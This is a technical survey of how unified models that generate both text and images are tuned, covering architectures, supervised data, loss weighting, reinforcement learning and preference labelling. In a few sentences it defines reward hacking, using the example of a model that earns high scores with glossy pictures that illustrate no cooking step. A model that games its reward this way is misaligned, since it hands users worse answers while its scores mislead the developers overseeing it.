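# Aligning generative models that produce both text and images

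## What these models are and what they are tuned to do

A unified model is a single generative model that takes in text and images and can produce both. It can reply with text, an image, or an interleaved answer, which alternates passages of text with generated images. Pretraining on trillions of tokens of text, pictures and video frames teaches the model to continue almost any document, but does not necessarily teach it to give people what they asked for. Developers therefore train it further, or tune it, on example answers, comparisons between answers, and scores.

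*DuoGen* (Shi, Zeng and colleagues) gives a typical request, in which a user sends a photograph of a dish and asks how to make grilled steak with vegetables like it. The model answers in six steps, from gathering the ingredients to plating, with pictures that include the tomatoes, broccoli and potatoes that go with the steak. A reader can cook from such an answer only if it meets several requirements at once. *DuoGen* scores five requirements separately, and *IntReal* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) scores seven, using travel guides, encyclopedia articles, cooking tutorials and illustrated stories. The pairing of the two sets below is approximate.

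| What the answer needs | How the steak recipe could fail | Shi and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct text | Two steps contradict each other | Text completeness | Text richness, text logicality |
| Good individual pictures | The tongs melt into the grill | Image quality | Image aesthetic |
| Pictures that match the text | The text asks for florets, the picture shows a whole head of broccoli | Image–text coherence | Context fidelity |
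| Pictures that match each other | The steak changes cut between seasoning and grilling | Image coherence | Subject consistency |
| Pictures that move the account forward | Two steps get nearly the same picture | No separate measure | Image diversity |
| A sensible number of pictures in sensible places | The ingredients get three pictures and the grilling none | Image completeness | Quantity compliance |

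None of these measures can replace another. Yu and colleagues computed rank correlations between every pair of their seven measures, averaged over five models, and all were below 0.42 in absolute value. They also vary the measures by task, checking subject consistency only in tutorials and stories, because a travel guide may reasonably show a harbour and then a museum.

The last row is the hardest to measure. Yu and colleagues tell the model how many pictures to make, based on the original page, so their score tests whether the model follows a number, not whether it would put pictures where they help. For many models the issue never comes up, because existing unified models typically need someone to fix the type of output in advance, as Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illuminating Unified Multimodal Model for Free-form Interleaved Text-Image Generation*. A good answer must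 also be safe, and a passage and a picture that are each harmless can be harmful together.

How a developer can tune one of these models depends on how it makes images, and above all on whether the developer can compute the probability that the model assigns to a particular image. Methods that learn from comparisons and scores make better answers more probable and worse ones less probable, so they need that probability or a substitute for it.

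### Images as tokens in one sequence

A language model writes by predicting one token at a time, each a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The same sequence can include images if a separate network, the tokenizer, first turns them into tokens. The tokenizer divides an image into a grid and replaces each cell with an image token, which is a discrete code from a learned codebook. A decoder turns these codes back into pixels.

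*Emu3.5* (2025) describes a model of the same name with 151,854 text tokens and 131,072 image tokens in its vocabulary. The model uses about 4,000 image tokens for a picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels. To illustrate a recipe, it predicts the words of the first step, then the image tokens of the first picture one by one, then the words of the second step. *VILA-U* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a finer scheme. Its tokenizer stores four codes at each position of a 16-by-16 grid, with each later code correcting the error left by the earlier ones, and a small extra network predicts the four codes in order.

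Both models output a probability for every token they might produce next. The exact probability of a picture's token sequence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on everything before it. One pass over the finished answer gives all of these probabilities. Tuning methods built for text therefore need little change, because the training procedure can treat a picture's tokens like a long passage of text.

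The model assigns probabilities to the codes, however, not to the pixels. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, a survey of the field by An, Lu and colleagues (2026), explains that developers normally train the tokenizer first and then freeze it, because changing it later would invalidate everything the main model had learned about its codes. If the tokenizer discards the fine print on a spice jar, rewarding the main model for legible labels will not recover that print from the codes.

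Critics of the design have complained about picture quality and speed. *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) made both complaints and chose a different design for its own model. Emu3.5 weakened the complaint about quality later that year, with results comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image on generation and editing. The complaint about speed was fair, since making 4,000 predictions in a row takes time. Emu3.5's developers added a final training stage, after which the model fills in all the tokens of an image in parallel over a few rounds, about 20 times faster. They put that stage after reinforcement learning so that the reward training could still use the simple token-by-token probabilities.

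### One network that predicts text and makes images by flow matching

Deng and colleagues' model, BAGEL, predicts text tokens in the usual way but generates pictures by flow matching. Training mixes real pictures with noise in random proportions, and the network learns the direction and speed, or velocity, at which each part of the mixture should move to recover the picture. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and follows the learned velocities in small steps until a clean picture remains. It works with a compressed numerical form of the picture, without a codebook, and a separate frozen network converts that form to and from pixels.

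BAGEL processes a single sequence with two sets of weights. One handles text and the features used for understanding images, the other handles the images being generated, and the two exchange information through shared attention at every layer. Each training image appears both as a noisy copy, from which the model learns to generate images, and as a clean copy, which it can use when producing later text and images. The fourth picture of the recipe can therefore draw on everything in the first three steps. Deng and colleagues also compared separate weights with shared ones in a smaller model, using the same data and the same computation per step. Separate weights gave lower error, most clearly on image generation, which they took as a sign that the two objectives may pull the network in different directions. This matters for tuning because improving one kind of output can make the other worse.

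In these models, the steps from noise to image are deterministic, so the same starting noise always gives the same image. The finished image has a probability in principle, but computing it means tracking, at every step, how much the velocity field spreads or squeezes the space around the current point. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) argues that this takes too much computation for reinforcement learning, and that without randomness in the steps, the model has too little variety for exploration.

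Its remedy is to add a little fresh noise at each step, in a way that leaves the overall distribution of pictures at every stage unchanged. Each step then becomes a random draw whose probability is easy to compute. *Flow-Factory* (2026), which describes a software library for this kind of training, also explains that the noisy version makes the log-probabilities available. The developer gets the probability of one path from noise to picture, which is a workable substitute for the probability of the picture itself. *Bridging Interleaved Multi-Modal Reasoning as a Unified Decision Process* (2026) instead puts the reward directly into the velocity-matching objective, which removes the need for step probabilities. Training on example answers doesn't need them either, because it uses only the error in the predicted velocity.

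### A language model that directs a separate image generator

DuoGen joins two existing networks, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model and a 2-billion-parameter image generator trained on video. The language model writes text until it predicts a special token that marks the start of an image. The image generator then takes in the language model's internal representation of the sequence so far, passed through a small connector, along with all the earlier images, which are treated as preceding video frames. The new image is added to the sequence, and the language model resumes writing.

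The decision to generate an image is therefore an ordinary token with an exact probability, and any method that tunes text can tune it. The same is true of Wang and colleagues' model, which otherwise resembles BAGEL. The image itself comes from a flow-matching generator and presents the difficulty described above.

The separation between the two networks is new. *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training* (2026) argues that a separate image module prevents training signals from passing end to end across text and images. DuoGen's developers block these signals deliberately, tuning the language model first and then freezing it while they tune the connector and the generator. This protects the language model's existing skills and lets them swap in a better component later, but the language model can't learn from a bad image to write a clearer lead-in. Deng and colleagues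 also worry that such designs compress a long context into a few signals for the generator. This concern applies more to some earlier systems than to DuoGen, whose generator receives the representations of all preceding tokens as well as the earlier images.

Developers can also train parts of a single network separately. *Wan-Weaver* (2026) does this with a BAGEL-like model, and Shi and colleagues say their two-stage procedure would work on BAGEL too. The model's design limits which weights a reward can change, and the developer chooses within those limits. According to An and colleagues, a reward updates the whole network in models with shared tokens, because no isolated part produces the images. They say that if a model has a distinct image pathway, developers usually apply image rewards only to that pathway.

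Besides these three designs, *Omni-Diffusion-Distill* (2026) describes a family of models that generate both text and images by starting from masked tokens and filling them in over repeated passes. Some of these models still use a continuous image decoder, so anyone planning to tune one has to check how it generates images.

### The stages of tuning and their vocabulary

Tuning usually begins with supervised tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good answers to example requests. For the steak recipe, the examples would be well-illustrated tutorials, and the model would learn their form, including roughly where pictures go. The examples don't directly show which of the model's own mistakes matter most.

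A preference pair consists of two answers to the same request, with a label marking the better one. The label may come from a person or from another model. With enough pairs, developers can train a reward model, which scores answers or picks the better of two as a stand-in for human judgment. They can also use a judge, a general vision-language model prompted to score or compare answers without special training for the task. Narrow automatic checks can also serve as rewards, such as a program that reads the lettering in a picture and compares it with the request.

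Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It measures both changes against a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before tuning, and keeps the tuned model close to that copy. DPO can work entirely from stored pairs, but those pairs may not contain the mistakes the model makes now.

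Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates new answers and learns from their scores. GRPO samples several answers to the same request and gives each one an advantage, which is how far its score is above or below the group's average, in standard deviations. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, again with a penalty for straying from the reference model. If all the recipes in a group earn the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group about which recipe to prefer.

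The score may cover only the finished answer, or it may include process rewards, which score intermediate steps, such as each picture as it appears. Either way, the score is a proxy for the intended standard, and a model can learn to raise the score without meeting it. Reward hacking occurs when the score rises while the answers get worse by that standard. For example, a model rewarded for attractive pictures might produce a series of glossy steak pictures that don't illustrate any particular cooking step.

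Developers usually pretrain the model, apply supervised tuning, collect preferences and train any reward model, and then apply DPO or reinforcement learning. Supervised tuning comes before these later steps because comparing sampled answers is useful only if some of them are decent. If a model never produces a picture in the right place, no sample can be rewarded for doing so. The supervised-tuned model then commonly serves as the reference model. Emu3.5 follows this order, with GRPO as the last step, while DuoGen's published procedure ends with its supervised stages.

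### Why tuning each part separately is not enough

Tuning text and pictures separately, each with the methods that work for it, does not train the relations between parts that several rows of the table above describe. For example, a model could write a correct instruction to slice the steak against the grain and pair it with an attractive picture of a whole steak on a board. A text score and a picture score would both be high, even though the picture doesn't show the instruction being followed.

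Results from Yu and colleagues suggest that skill at producing both text and images does not guarantee that the two will agree. Nano Banana 2, a commercial system from Google, scored 90.8 out of 100 for text richness, while no open model scored above 28.2, and its pictures were narrowly the best-looking. But it scored only 76.7 on context fidelity, which measures whether the next picture fits the text and images before it. SenseNova-U1, an open model specialised for interleaved answers, scored 87.3.

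The same paper also has the best evidence for the other side. Supervised tuning of SenseNova-U1 on interleaved examples raised text richness from 21.8 to 28.2, but lowered image aesthetic from 79.6 to 75.1 and context fidelity from 87.3 to 83.0. Reinforcement learning on the pictures alone then raised context fidelity to 85.6 and image aesthetic to 78.5. The text kept nearly all its gains, and the mean over all seven measures went from 72.3 to 73.8. The paper concludes that training one kind of output can improve the whole answer.

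This result is real, but it supports the simple plan less than it seems to. The model drew the next picture in a real document, given the earlier text and images, and part of the reward checked the picture against requirements derived from that context. So the training changed only how the model draws, while the score covered text and pictures together. The rewards also closely resembled the measures used in the final test, so some improvement on those measures is unsurprising. Image aesthetic and context fidelity both ended slightly lower than before any of this tuning. The procedure also could not repair text that misdescribes a picture already on the page. The result suggests that developers can update one part at a time, provided the score they use also covers the other part.

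A single score for the whole answer does not show which part was wrong. Suppose a six-step recipe gets a low score because the fourth picture shows chicken. In the kind of training that *CLEAR* (2026) describes, text tokens and the denoising steps of an image both get credit from the same final answer, so the five good pictures and all the correct instructions become slightly less probable along with the bad picture. These errors partly cancel over many samples, because good instructions also appear in answers that score well, but learning is slow and noisy, especially for longer answers.

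*UniGRPO* (2026) nonetheless argues for tuning text and images jointly, and treats the request, the written reasoning and the image as one chain of decisions. Its experiments cover only answers with a single image. The stated reason is that no open model could natively produce full interleaved answers, although Emu3.5 was already openly available by then. A fault in a single-image answer can be in only two places, the reasoning or the image, whereas a recipe with six illustrated steps has twelve, plus all the relations between them. Process rewards help narrow the search, but if the fourth picture wrongly shows chicken and the fifth step then describes chicken, scoring each step in isolation may not reveal the error in the fifth.

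## Supervised tuning on text-and-image answers

In supervised tuning, the example answer gives the model a target for every word and picture, so the developer does not have to work out which part of an answer was at fault. But few such examples exist, because people rarely answer questions with several paragraphs and a matching picture for each. Developers therefore build most of their examples from material made for other purposes, and the tuned model tends to have the same gaps as that material.

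### Choosing tasks and writing requests

Developers choose the tasks first, because the tasks determine where to look for data. *Emu3.5* describes four kinds of interleaved answer. Visual narrative is storytelling with pictures, and visual guidance is step-by-step instruction, like the steak recipe. In world exploration, the user moves through an imagined place while the model shows and describes each new view. Embodied manipulation breaks a robot's job into subtasks, each with a written instruction and a picture of the intended result.

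Each task then needs requests, and in two projects people wrote only the starting questions and models generated many more from them. For DuoGen, Shi and colleagues chose eight everyday domains, and annotators split these into 151 subcategories and wrote about ten questions for each. OpenAI's o3 model expanded these 1,500 questions into 15,270 requests. For the InterSyn dataset, Feng, Sun and colleagues (*A High-Quality Dataset and Reliable Evaluation for Interleaved Image-Text Generation*, 2025) asked 25 people for 40 questions each, turned the best ones into templates, and combined the templates with 3,500 topics.

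### Where the answers come from

Answers commissioned from people would match a user's needs most closely, but each one requires an illustrator as well as a writer. None of the large tuning sets described here relies on them.

How-to websites are the next best source, because people did write and illustrate those pages. *CoMM* (Chen, Li et al., 2024) collects 227,000 documents with 2.28 million images from sites such as WikiHow, eHow and Instructables. CoMM documents most often have four images, and the mean is ten. Documents in MMC4 and OBELICS, two earlier collections of general web pages, most often have two and one, respectively. A model learns little about illustrating a process from a page with one picture. In one of the paper's examples, a model trained on MMC4 skipped the steps for making a dessert and went straight to the finished dish.

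GPT-4o scored CoMM at 8.9 out of 10 for agreement between text and images, compared with 4.7 for MMC4 and 3.8 for OBELICS. Part of that gap comes from how Chen and colleagues filtered CoMM. They had already used similar models to remove documents that scored badly on similar questions.

Web pages don't include a user request for the model to answer, and they often lack good photographs. Shi and colleagues also found stray links, an uneven tone and poor user-uploaded pictures in CoMM. By the time they trained on it, dead image links had reduced the dataset to about 200,000 documents.

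Video can supply enough interleaved text and images for training. Emu3.5's developers used 63 million videos for pretraining, or about 790 years of footage. Software split each video into scenes and kept frames from each one, and speech recognition turned the narration into timestamped text. Sorting the frames and text by time produces an interleaved sequence. A cooking video, for example, usually shows the same cook and kitchen throughout, which helps the model learn to keep a subject consistent across images.

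However, video transcripts often wander off topic, one video may contain several stories, and neighbouring frames look much alike. *Images in Sentences* (2026) notes that video datasets in general have such similar frames and rarely link distinct visual ideas. For the tuning set, Emu3.5's developers removed near-duplicate frames, captioned the rest, and used a text-only model to find where each story began and ended from the captions and transcript. They used captions instead of the frames themselves because existing vision-language models performed poorly on long inputs of many images and passages. This produced 430,000 stories, and a similar procedure produced 960,000 how-to guides.

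The remaining option is to have stronger models generate the whole answer. InterSyn contains 1.8 million single exchanges and 50,000 longer dialogues made this way. A language model drafts a question, a second model criticises it, and the first revises it. The text answer and a caption for its picture go through the same loop. An image generator then makes a picture from the caption. A vision-language model compares the picture with the question and answer, and its criticism is used to revise the caption. Each loop runs for up to three rounds.

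Compared with no refinement, three rounds raised human judges' scores for how well text and picture work together from 3.79 to 4.52, but raised image quality only from 4.42 to 4.44. A better caption changes what the generator draws without improving its drawing ability. *Images in Sentences* makes the same criticism of synthetic data generally, and adds that such data is hard to keep varied at scale. InterSyn's procedure also makes only one text and one picture per turn, so it teaches a model to illustrate a reply, but not to write a recipe that alternates six steps with six pictures.

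Supervised tuning can improve how well a model's text and images work together. Feng and colleagues tuned four models on samples of 25,000 to 200,000 examples and scored them with a vision-language model that they had trained on human ratings. BAGEL's score for how well text and images work together rose from 2.87 to 3.56 with 50,000 examples and to 4.02 with 200,000, while its image quality stayed at about 4.2. These results somewhat overstate the benefit, since 3,500 of the 4,000 test questions came from the same procedure as the training questions.

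### Filtering and repair

Long answers are easily spoiled because one bad step makes the whole example unusable. Yu and colleagues filtered more than a million web and video sequences, starting with the checks that needed the least compute. They first checked file sizes and shapes, then ran small vision models to catch blurred pictures, watermarks, faces and near-duplicates. A large vision-language model captioned the remaining pictures and polished the text around them, with instructions to trust the original text over its own captions. It also wrote a user request and a chain of reasoning for each document. Only about 10% of the sequences survived. A six-step answer would survive at about the same rate if each step had a 68% chance of passing and one failure ruled out the whole answer.

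Checking whether a picture suits its text is harder than checking either one alone. A common tool is CLIP, a model trained to match single images with their captions. Chen and colleagues used it only to remove the worst mismatches because, unlike a caption, a recipe step such as "Fold in the rest" makes sense only after the earlier steps. They passed the remaining documents to a larger model that could take the context into account.

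Another approach is to repair documents rather than reject them. Shi and colleagues started with 347,000 pages and dropped those without usable images, leaving 268,000. Language models then removed links and formatting errors, deleted repeated pictures, moved each picture to follow the passage it illustrates, and rewrote each page as a user's question and an assistant's reply. The team added about 30,000 fully synthetic examples because their pictures were sharper and more consistent.

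Their comparison of the three kinds of data is the most useful evidence on this choice. Each row shows the scores out of 10 that GPT-4o gave on CoMM's test.

| Tuning data | Completeness | Image quality | Relevance of pictures to text |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoMM as published | 6.45 | 6.30 | 4.42 |
| CoMM after repair | 8.15 | 7.79 | 5.91 |
| Repaired CoMM plus synthetic examples | 9.45 | 9.48 | 7.58 |

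Repair and synthetic data helped by similar amounts. A model judge may score machine-made text and pictures higher for their even polish, so the last row probably overstates the benefit to readers.

In most of these pipelines, a model writes the request from the finished answer, so the request always suits the answer. As a result, the tuning data contains few vague questions or questions that need no picture.

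### Setting the mixture

Interleaved answers are only part of a tuning set. *Emu3.5* gives the fullest published breakdown.

| Task | Tokens (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| General: text, questions about images, images from text | 29.7 | 20% |
| Any-to-image: editing and combining pictures | 56.2 | 37% |
| Visual narrative | 10.1 | 7% |
| Visual guidance | 22.5 | 15% |
| World exploration | 17.5 | 12% |
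| Embodied manipulation | 14.1 | 9% |

The general tasks drew on about 17.6 million examples and the four interleaved tasks on only 2.6 million, but the interleaved tasks account for more than twice as many tokens because each interleaved example contains several pictures. A developer who applied the shares to example counts instead of token counts would train on a quite different mixture.

The largest share of the tuning data consists of single images generated from instructions and, usually, other images. Wang and colleagues also train on such data separately, arguing that interleaved training is easier for a model that can already generate an image to fit its context. An illustrated recipe, for example, may require six such images.

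According to An and colleagues, tuning sets are much smaller than pretraining sets and heavily weighted towards text conversations, so developers of shared-token models have to restore the balance deliberately. They cite a warning from the developers of Chameleon, an early model of this kind, that an unbalanced mixture teaches the model to favour one type of output regardless of the request. A model that has seen mostly text replies, for example, may keep producing text when the user needs a picture. The right ratio depends on what the model already does well. The developers of Janus-Pro, another unified model, used equal parts generation and understanding data in pretraining, then moved to 40% generation and 60% understanding in tuning to favour understanding.

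### Weighting text against image tokens

For a model that predicts image tokens, the training loss is a weighted sum over all the tokens in the answer:

$$L = -\frac{1}{Z}\left(\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{text}} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \;+\; w \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{image}} \log p(x_j \mid x_{<j})\right)$$

Each term is small when the model gives the correct token a high probability. The weight $w$ sets how much an image token counts relative to a text token, and $Z$ is a normalising constant, such as the number of tokens. The user's request is part of the context, but its tokens are left out of the sum because the model is being trained to answer requests, not to write them.

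An answer with 150 text tokens and two pictures of 1,024 tokens each has 2,198 loss terms, of which 2,048, or 93%, come from the images. If $w$ is 0.5, the weight Emu3.5 used in pretraining, the image terms count as 1,024 against 150 for text, or 87% of the total. Text and images would count equally at a weight of about 0.07. The decision to include pictures at all depends on the two markers that open them, which make up less than 0.1% of the terms.

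In tuning, Emu3.5's developers set the weight $w$ to 1.0 for the first stage and 0.5 for the second, which used larger pictures. A square picture in a tutorial grew from 512 to 720 pixels a side, which raised its token count from 1,024 to 2,025. Halving the weight so kept each picture counting for almost exactly as much as before.

Whether text or images have more influence on the weights depends on the gradient, the change to the weights that each part of the loss produces, so it can't be determined from the number of terms alone. In *Pareto LoRA*, Wei, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) measured the gradients while tuning Emu2, an older model that predicts images as continuous vectors, on CoMM's four tasks. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. On three of the four tasks, the text gradient was much stronger, and the tuned model wrote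 fluent text but produced blurred images.

They argue that no fixed weight can correct this, because the size and even the direction of the imbalance vary between tasks, layers and stages of training. Their method computes the two gradients separately. If they conflict, it searches for a combination that improves both objectives. If they agree but one is far larger, it scales up the smaller. For generating images from text, the quality score rose from 1.67 to 2.12 on a scale of 1 to 5, slightly above the 2.06 that the model reached when tuned on images alone. A score of 2.12 is still poor, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the imbalance does harm than that the method fixes it. The result is still a reason to log the two gradients as well as the two losses.

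### The loss when images come from flow matching

A flow-matching model has no image tokens to predict, so the second sum disappears. Its place goes to the error in the predicted velocity $v_\theta$, where $z_1$ is the compressed picture, $z_0$ the noise, $t$ the picture's share of the mixture and $c$ the context:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,z_1, \qquad L_{\text{flow}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert v_\theta(z_t, t, c) - (z_1 - z_0)\rVert^2$$

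*InternVL-U* (2026) uses this form and adds the two losses as $\alpha L_{\text{text}} + \beta L_{\text{flow}}$, with weights that change between training stages.

The 93% calculation no longer applies because the text loss is a log-probability and the image loss is a squared error, so equal values don't make them equally important. How a developer averages the losses also matters. *WeLM-Image* (2026) averages the text loss over text tokens but averages the image loss within each picture first. A picture of 1536 by 1536 pixels therefore counts the same as one of 1024 by 1024, although it has 2.25 times as many positions.

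Published weights for the text and image losses differ. An and colleagues report that Transfusion, an early hybrid of text prediction and image denoising, multiplied its image loss by 5 after a preliminary search. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) gives weights of 1 for text and 3 for images as an example, but explains that such weights transfer poorly because the size of the flow loss depends on the encoder that compresses the images. A weight of 3 may make the image loss overwhelm the text loss with one encoder and leave images undertrained with another. The paper tests a remedy that keeps a running average of the two losses and rescales both towards it at every step, which shrinks the larger and enlarges the smaller. This balances the values of the losses, but judging by Wei and colleagues' measurements, the gradients may still be unequal.

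The loss should exclude some parts of a training example. *Breaking Dual Bottlenecks* (2026) trains a model to draw a picture, criticise it and try again, so its examples contain failed drafts. If the loss covered those drafts, the model would learn to draw failures. The loss therefore excludes them, but they stay in the context so that the model can learn to respond to them. A developer could likewise keep a web tutorial with good text and one poor photograph by excluding the photograph from the loss.

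### Two training procedures

*Emu3.5* tunes the whole network on all tasks together, in two stages of 3,000 steps with 1,024 sequences per step.

| Setting | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Longest sequence | 16,384 tokens | 32,768 tokens |
| Picture size, stories and guides | 512 pixels | 720 pixels |
| Picture size, any-to-image | 768 pixels | 1,024 pixels |
| Weight on image tokens | 1.0 | 0.5 |

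The learning rate was 6 × 10⁻⁶, a little below the rate at the end of pretraining. Multiplying steps, sequences and lengths gives about 151 billion tokens, which matches the total of the task table. The table therefore seems to record what the model processed and not how much distinct data there was. (The paper's text gives the figure as 150 billion "samples", evidently a slip for tokens.)

Reinforcement learning followed, on about 10,000 requests for each task plus 1,000 samples of human feedback. Each GRPO group contained eight answers. General rewards scored appearance and the match between picture and text, while others scored lettering, the similarity of faces or the consistency of a story. A separate round on 58,000 any-to-image and 50,000 text-to-image requests improved single pictures. In joint training on all tasks, the average reward rose from about 4.5 to over 7.1 on a scale of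 1 to 10. The developers say that combining many rewards naturally prevents the model from hacking any one of them, but the rise in reward cannot confirm this, because the model was trained to increase those same rewards.

DuoGen trains text and image generation separately. In the first stage, Shi and colleagues trained only the language model, on the 298,000 conversations. The loss included the token that calls the image generator, so the model learned when to generate an image. Because the loss included no image tokens, that token made up a far larger share of it than it would in a shared-token model.

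For the second stage, the team froze the language model and picked one image at random from each sequence as the generator's target. They also cut 5 million videos into five-second clips and paired the first and last frames of each clip with a machine-written description of what changed between them. Public datasets for image generation and editing completed the mixture. The team had kept the video descriptions out of the first stage because they were poor examples of conversation, and the team feared that training on them would damage the language model's existing conversational behavior. Freezing the model removed that risk in the second stage.

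The resulting model, DuoGen, scored 7.76 out of 10 for the relevance of its pictures on CoMM's test, while the best of three older open models scored 2.71. GPT-5 rated the text from Google's Nano Banana more complete than DuoGen's on both of the team's own test sets, but ten students who compared 475 cases slightly preferred DuoGen's text. The students clearly preferred Nano Banana's picture quality. The 700 test requests came from the same pool as the synthetic training requests, which helped DuoGen. The team's ablation varied only the data, so it can't show whether training in two stages works better than joint training.

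*UniWeaver* (2026) uses a smaller intervention, tuning BAGEL with LoRA on the UniWeaver-10K dataset while freezing the weights that generate images. This preserves the model's ability to generate images but leaves any faults in that ability uncorrected.

### Checking the result

A falling loss doesn't reliably show that the model's answers have improved, because image terms dominate the loss and it measures only how well the model predicts the next piece of an answer that is correct so far. The developer has to generate complete answers to held-out requests and check them for specific failures.

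Text-only answers are the easiest failure to detect. It is enough to count the images in each answer and check whether the answer reached its length limit before producing them. On the quantity-compliance measure from Yu and colleagues, Emu3.5 scored 39.7 out of 100, and SenseNova-U1's version for interleaved answers scored 95.3. BAGEL, which could not interleave until Yu and colleagues tuned it, scored 62.8. If images are missing, the first causes to check are a training mixture with too much text and too little weight on the token that starts an image.

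Pictures that ignore the text are harder to catch, since each one may look fine. One test is to change a single instruction, say from florets to whole broccoli, and generate the picture again from the same starting noise. If the picture stays the same, the instruction had no effect on it. Another sign is that consecutive pictures are nearly identical while the text moves on, which Yu and colleagues found to be common. They detect this by comparing neighbouring pictures with a vision model. Training on video frames that barely differ could plausibly encourage this repetition.

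Characters and objects drift for a different reason. During tuning, the fourth picture always follows three real ones, but in use it follows three that the model made, including any errors in them. *Self-correction Optimization for Interleaved Multimodal Generation* (2026) describes how small deviations in early rounds build up until the subject has changed, and how models rely too heavily on the latest picture. Yu and colleagues' consistency score rose from 63.4 to 67.5 after they tuned SenseNova-U1, but they measured it by asking for one picture after a real context. That test can't detect drift across a series of the model's own pictures, so the developer should also compare the first and last pictures of complete answers.

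Longer examples help to some extent. Feng and colleagues tuned VARGPT-v1.1, another unified model, on 50,000 examples of either single exchanges or dialogues. By the third turn, its score for text completeness had fallen from 3.68 to 3.05 after training on single exchanges, but only from 3.64 to 3.48 after training on dialogues. *Scaling Unified Multimodal Models to Long-Horizon Interleaved Generation* (2026) addresses the cause more directly. After supervised tuning on about 100,000 examples, it adds a round of training on sequences that include the model's own earlier output, to train it to continue from imperfect pictures.

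The last failure is a loss of image understanding, which interleaved answers do not reveal. After tuning on 50,000 InterSyn examples, BAGEL fell from 55.3 to 52.8 on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images, and scored lower on the other three understanding tests that Feng and colleagues reported for it. They describe understanding as robust, and the losses are small, but two other models also scored lower on most of the tests, and only VILA-U improved slightly. Larger or narrower tuning runs could cause larger losses. Emu3.5's 30 billion tokens of general tasks serve partly as a safeguard against this, and a developer who leaves such data out should at least run the understanding tests before and after tuning.

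## Collecting human preferences over text-and-image answers

Preference pairs can teach a model which of two flawed answers people would rather have, which supervised tuning does not. Those organising the labelling must decide whether annotators judge each turn or the whole conversation, whether they give one verdict or score several qualities, and whether they explain their choices in writing. They must also decide how much of the work to give to a model. These decisions matter more for text-and-image answers than for text alone, because often one answer has the better text and the other has the better images.

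### One pair, labelled in different ways

Suppose an annotator who wants to cook the dish compares two answers to the request for a grilled steak recipe. Answer A gives correct cooking times and tells the reader to rest the meat, but in two of its pictures the tongs merge with the grill. Answer B has clean, attractive pictures, but its text omits the cooking time for the vegetables and tells the reader to slice the steak straight off the grill. The annotator slightly prefers A. The table shows how much of that judgment each scheme records, using scores from 0 to 3.

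| Labelling scheme | What it records for this pair |
|---|---|
| Single verdict | A |
| Verdict with strength | A, slightly |
| Verdict under a named criterion | A for instructions; B for pictures |
| Scores on four qualities | A: text 3, picture quality 1, match between text and pictures 2, fit with the conversation 3. B: 1, 3, 2, 3 |
| Written critique | A: the tongs merge with the grill in pictures three and five, so redraw them. B: add a time for the vegetables and let the meat rest |

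A single verdict is easy enough to collect by the million. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model for single pictures that learned from about 5 million votes, after its developers removed careless voters and poor prompts. The reward captures composition and general appeal but does not explicitly check whether the picture follows the request, so the developers add separate scores for missing content and unwanted additions. A recipe with six pictures has many more relations among its text and pictures to check, so a single vote on it leaves out more.

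Recording the strength of a preference takes the annotator almost no extra effort. *OpenING* (2024), a benchmark for interleaved answers, has people pick one winner per answer with seven criteria in mind. Annotators who see a tie must still record which way they lean. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which tested this only for text, ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They picked the same side 73.9% of the time if they had first called it "much better", but only 58.6% if they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, but the gap is a reason to give slight preferences less weight in training.

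*Omni-Reward* (2025) stores the criterion next to each label and allows ties. The steak pair then becomes two records with opposite preferences, both correct. Scoring each quality separately also keeps the disagreement visible and lets the developer decide afterwards how much each quality should count. The developer has to make that decision here because both answers total 9 points. A wins if text counts for more, and B wins if picture quality does.

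### How InterMT builds conversations to label

*INTERMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents the most detailed scheme. The InterMT dataset contains 15,604 seed questions, 52,600 conversations and 32,459 human preference annotations. The conversations average 5.33 images, and 42% have five or more turns.

The team built it in four stages, starting with 100,000 image-and-text examples. About 72% came from public datasets, 23% from websites and 5% from the researchers. GPT-4o helped pick out the examples likely to lead to a longer conversation, such as those with vague or multi-step requests, and rewrite them as seed questions.

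In the second stage, models wrote both sides of the conversation, because the team judged that existing models could not yet produce good interleaved answers unaided. Models acting as a curious user proposed ten follow-up questions per turn, such as a challenge to the last answer or a request for the next step. The software kept one to three that were well formed and not too similar. For each of these, other models wrote at least ten candidate answers, and two to four were kept. An answer that needed a picture contained a placeholder with a short caption, and GPT-4o chose whether to fill it using an image generator, an image editor or a web search.

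Each surviving answer can lead to several new questions, so the conversations form a tree. With two follow-up questions per round and three answers to each, every path splits into six, and five rounds produce 7,776 paths. Before annotators saw the paths, the team pruned those with irrelevant pictures or questions that strayed too far from the topic.

How the software chooses pictures also affects what annotators compare. It gives 70% of the weight to resolution, sharpness, contrast, colour and brightness, and 30% to CLIP's estimate of how well the picture fits the text. The effective weight on fit is probably lower, because the software rescales each quality measurement to span 0 to 1 across the candidates but does not rescale the CLIP scores, which tend to lie close together. When a model scores pictures inside interleaved answers, Wang and colleagues instead give 60% of the weight to consistency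 with the text and 40% to quality.

In the third stage, people scored and compared the remaining branches. In the fourth, the team reassembled the preferred branches into trees at least five turns deep, for training.

If a developer wants to tune BAGEL on this dataset, the pairs may not contain the mistakes that BAGEL makes, because the answers came from large models directing separate image tools. The annotators were also judging conversations between machines, so they could say whether a reply looked helpful but had not needed the help themselves.

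### The nine dimensions

InterMT's annotators score each turn on four qualities and the whole conversation on five, rating each quality from 0 to 3. The steak examples below illustrate the definitions.

| Level | Dimension | What would lower the score |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | Image–text consistency | The text describes florets, the picture shows a whole head of broccoli |
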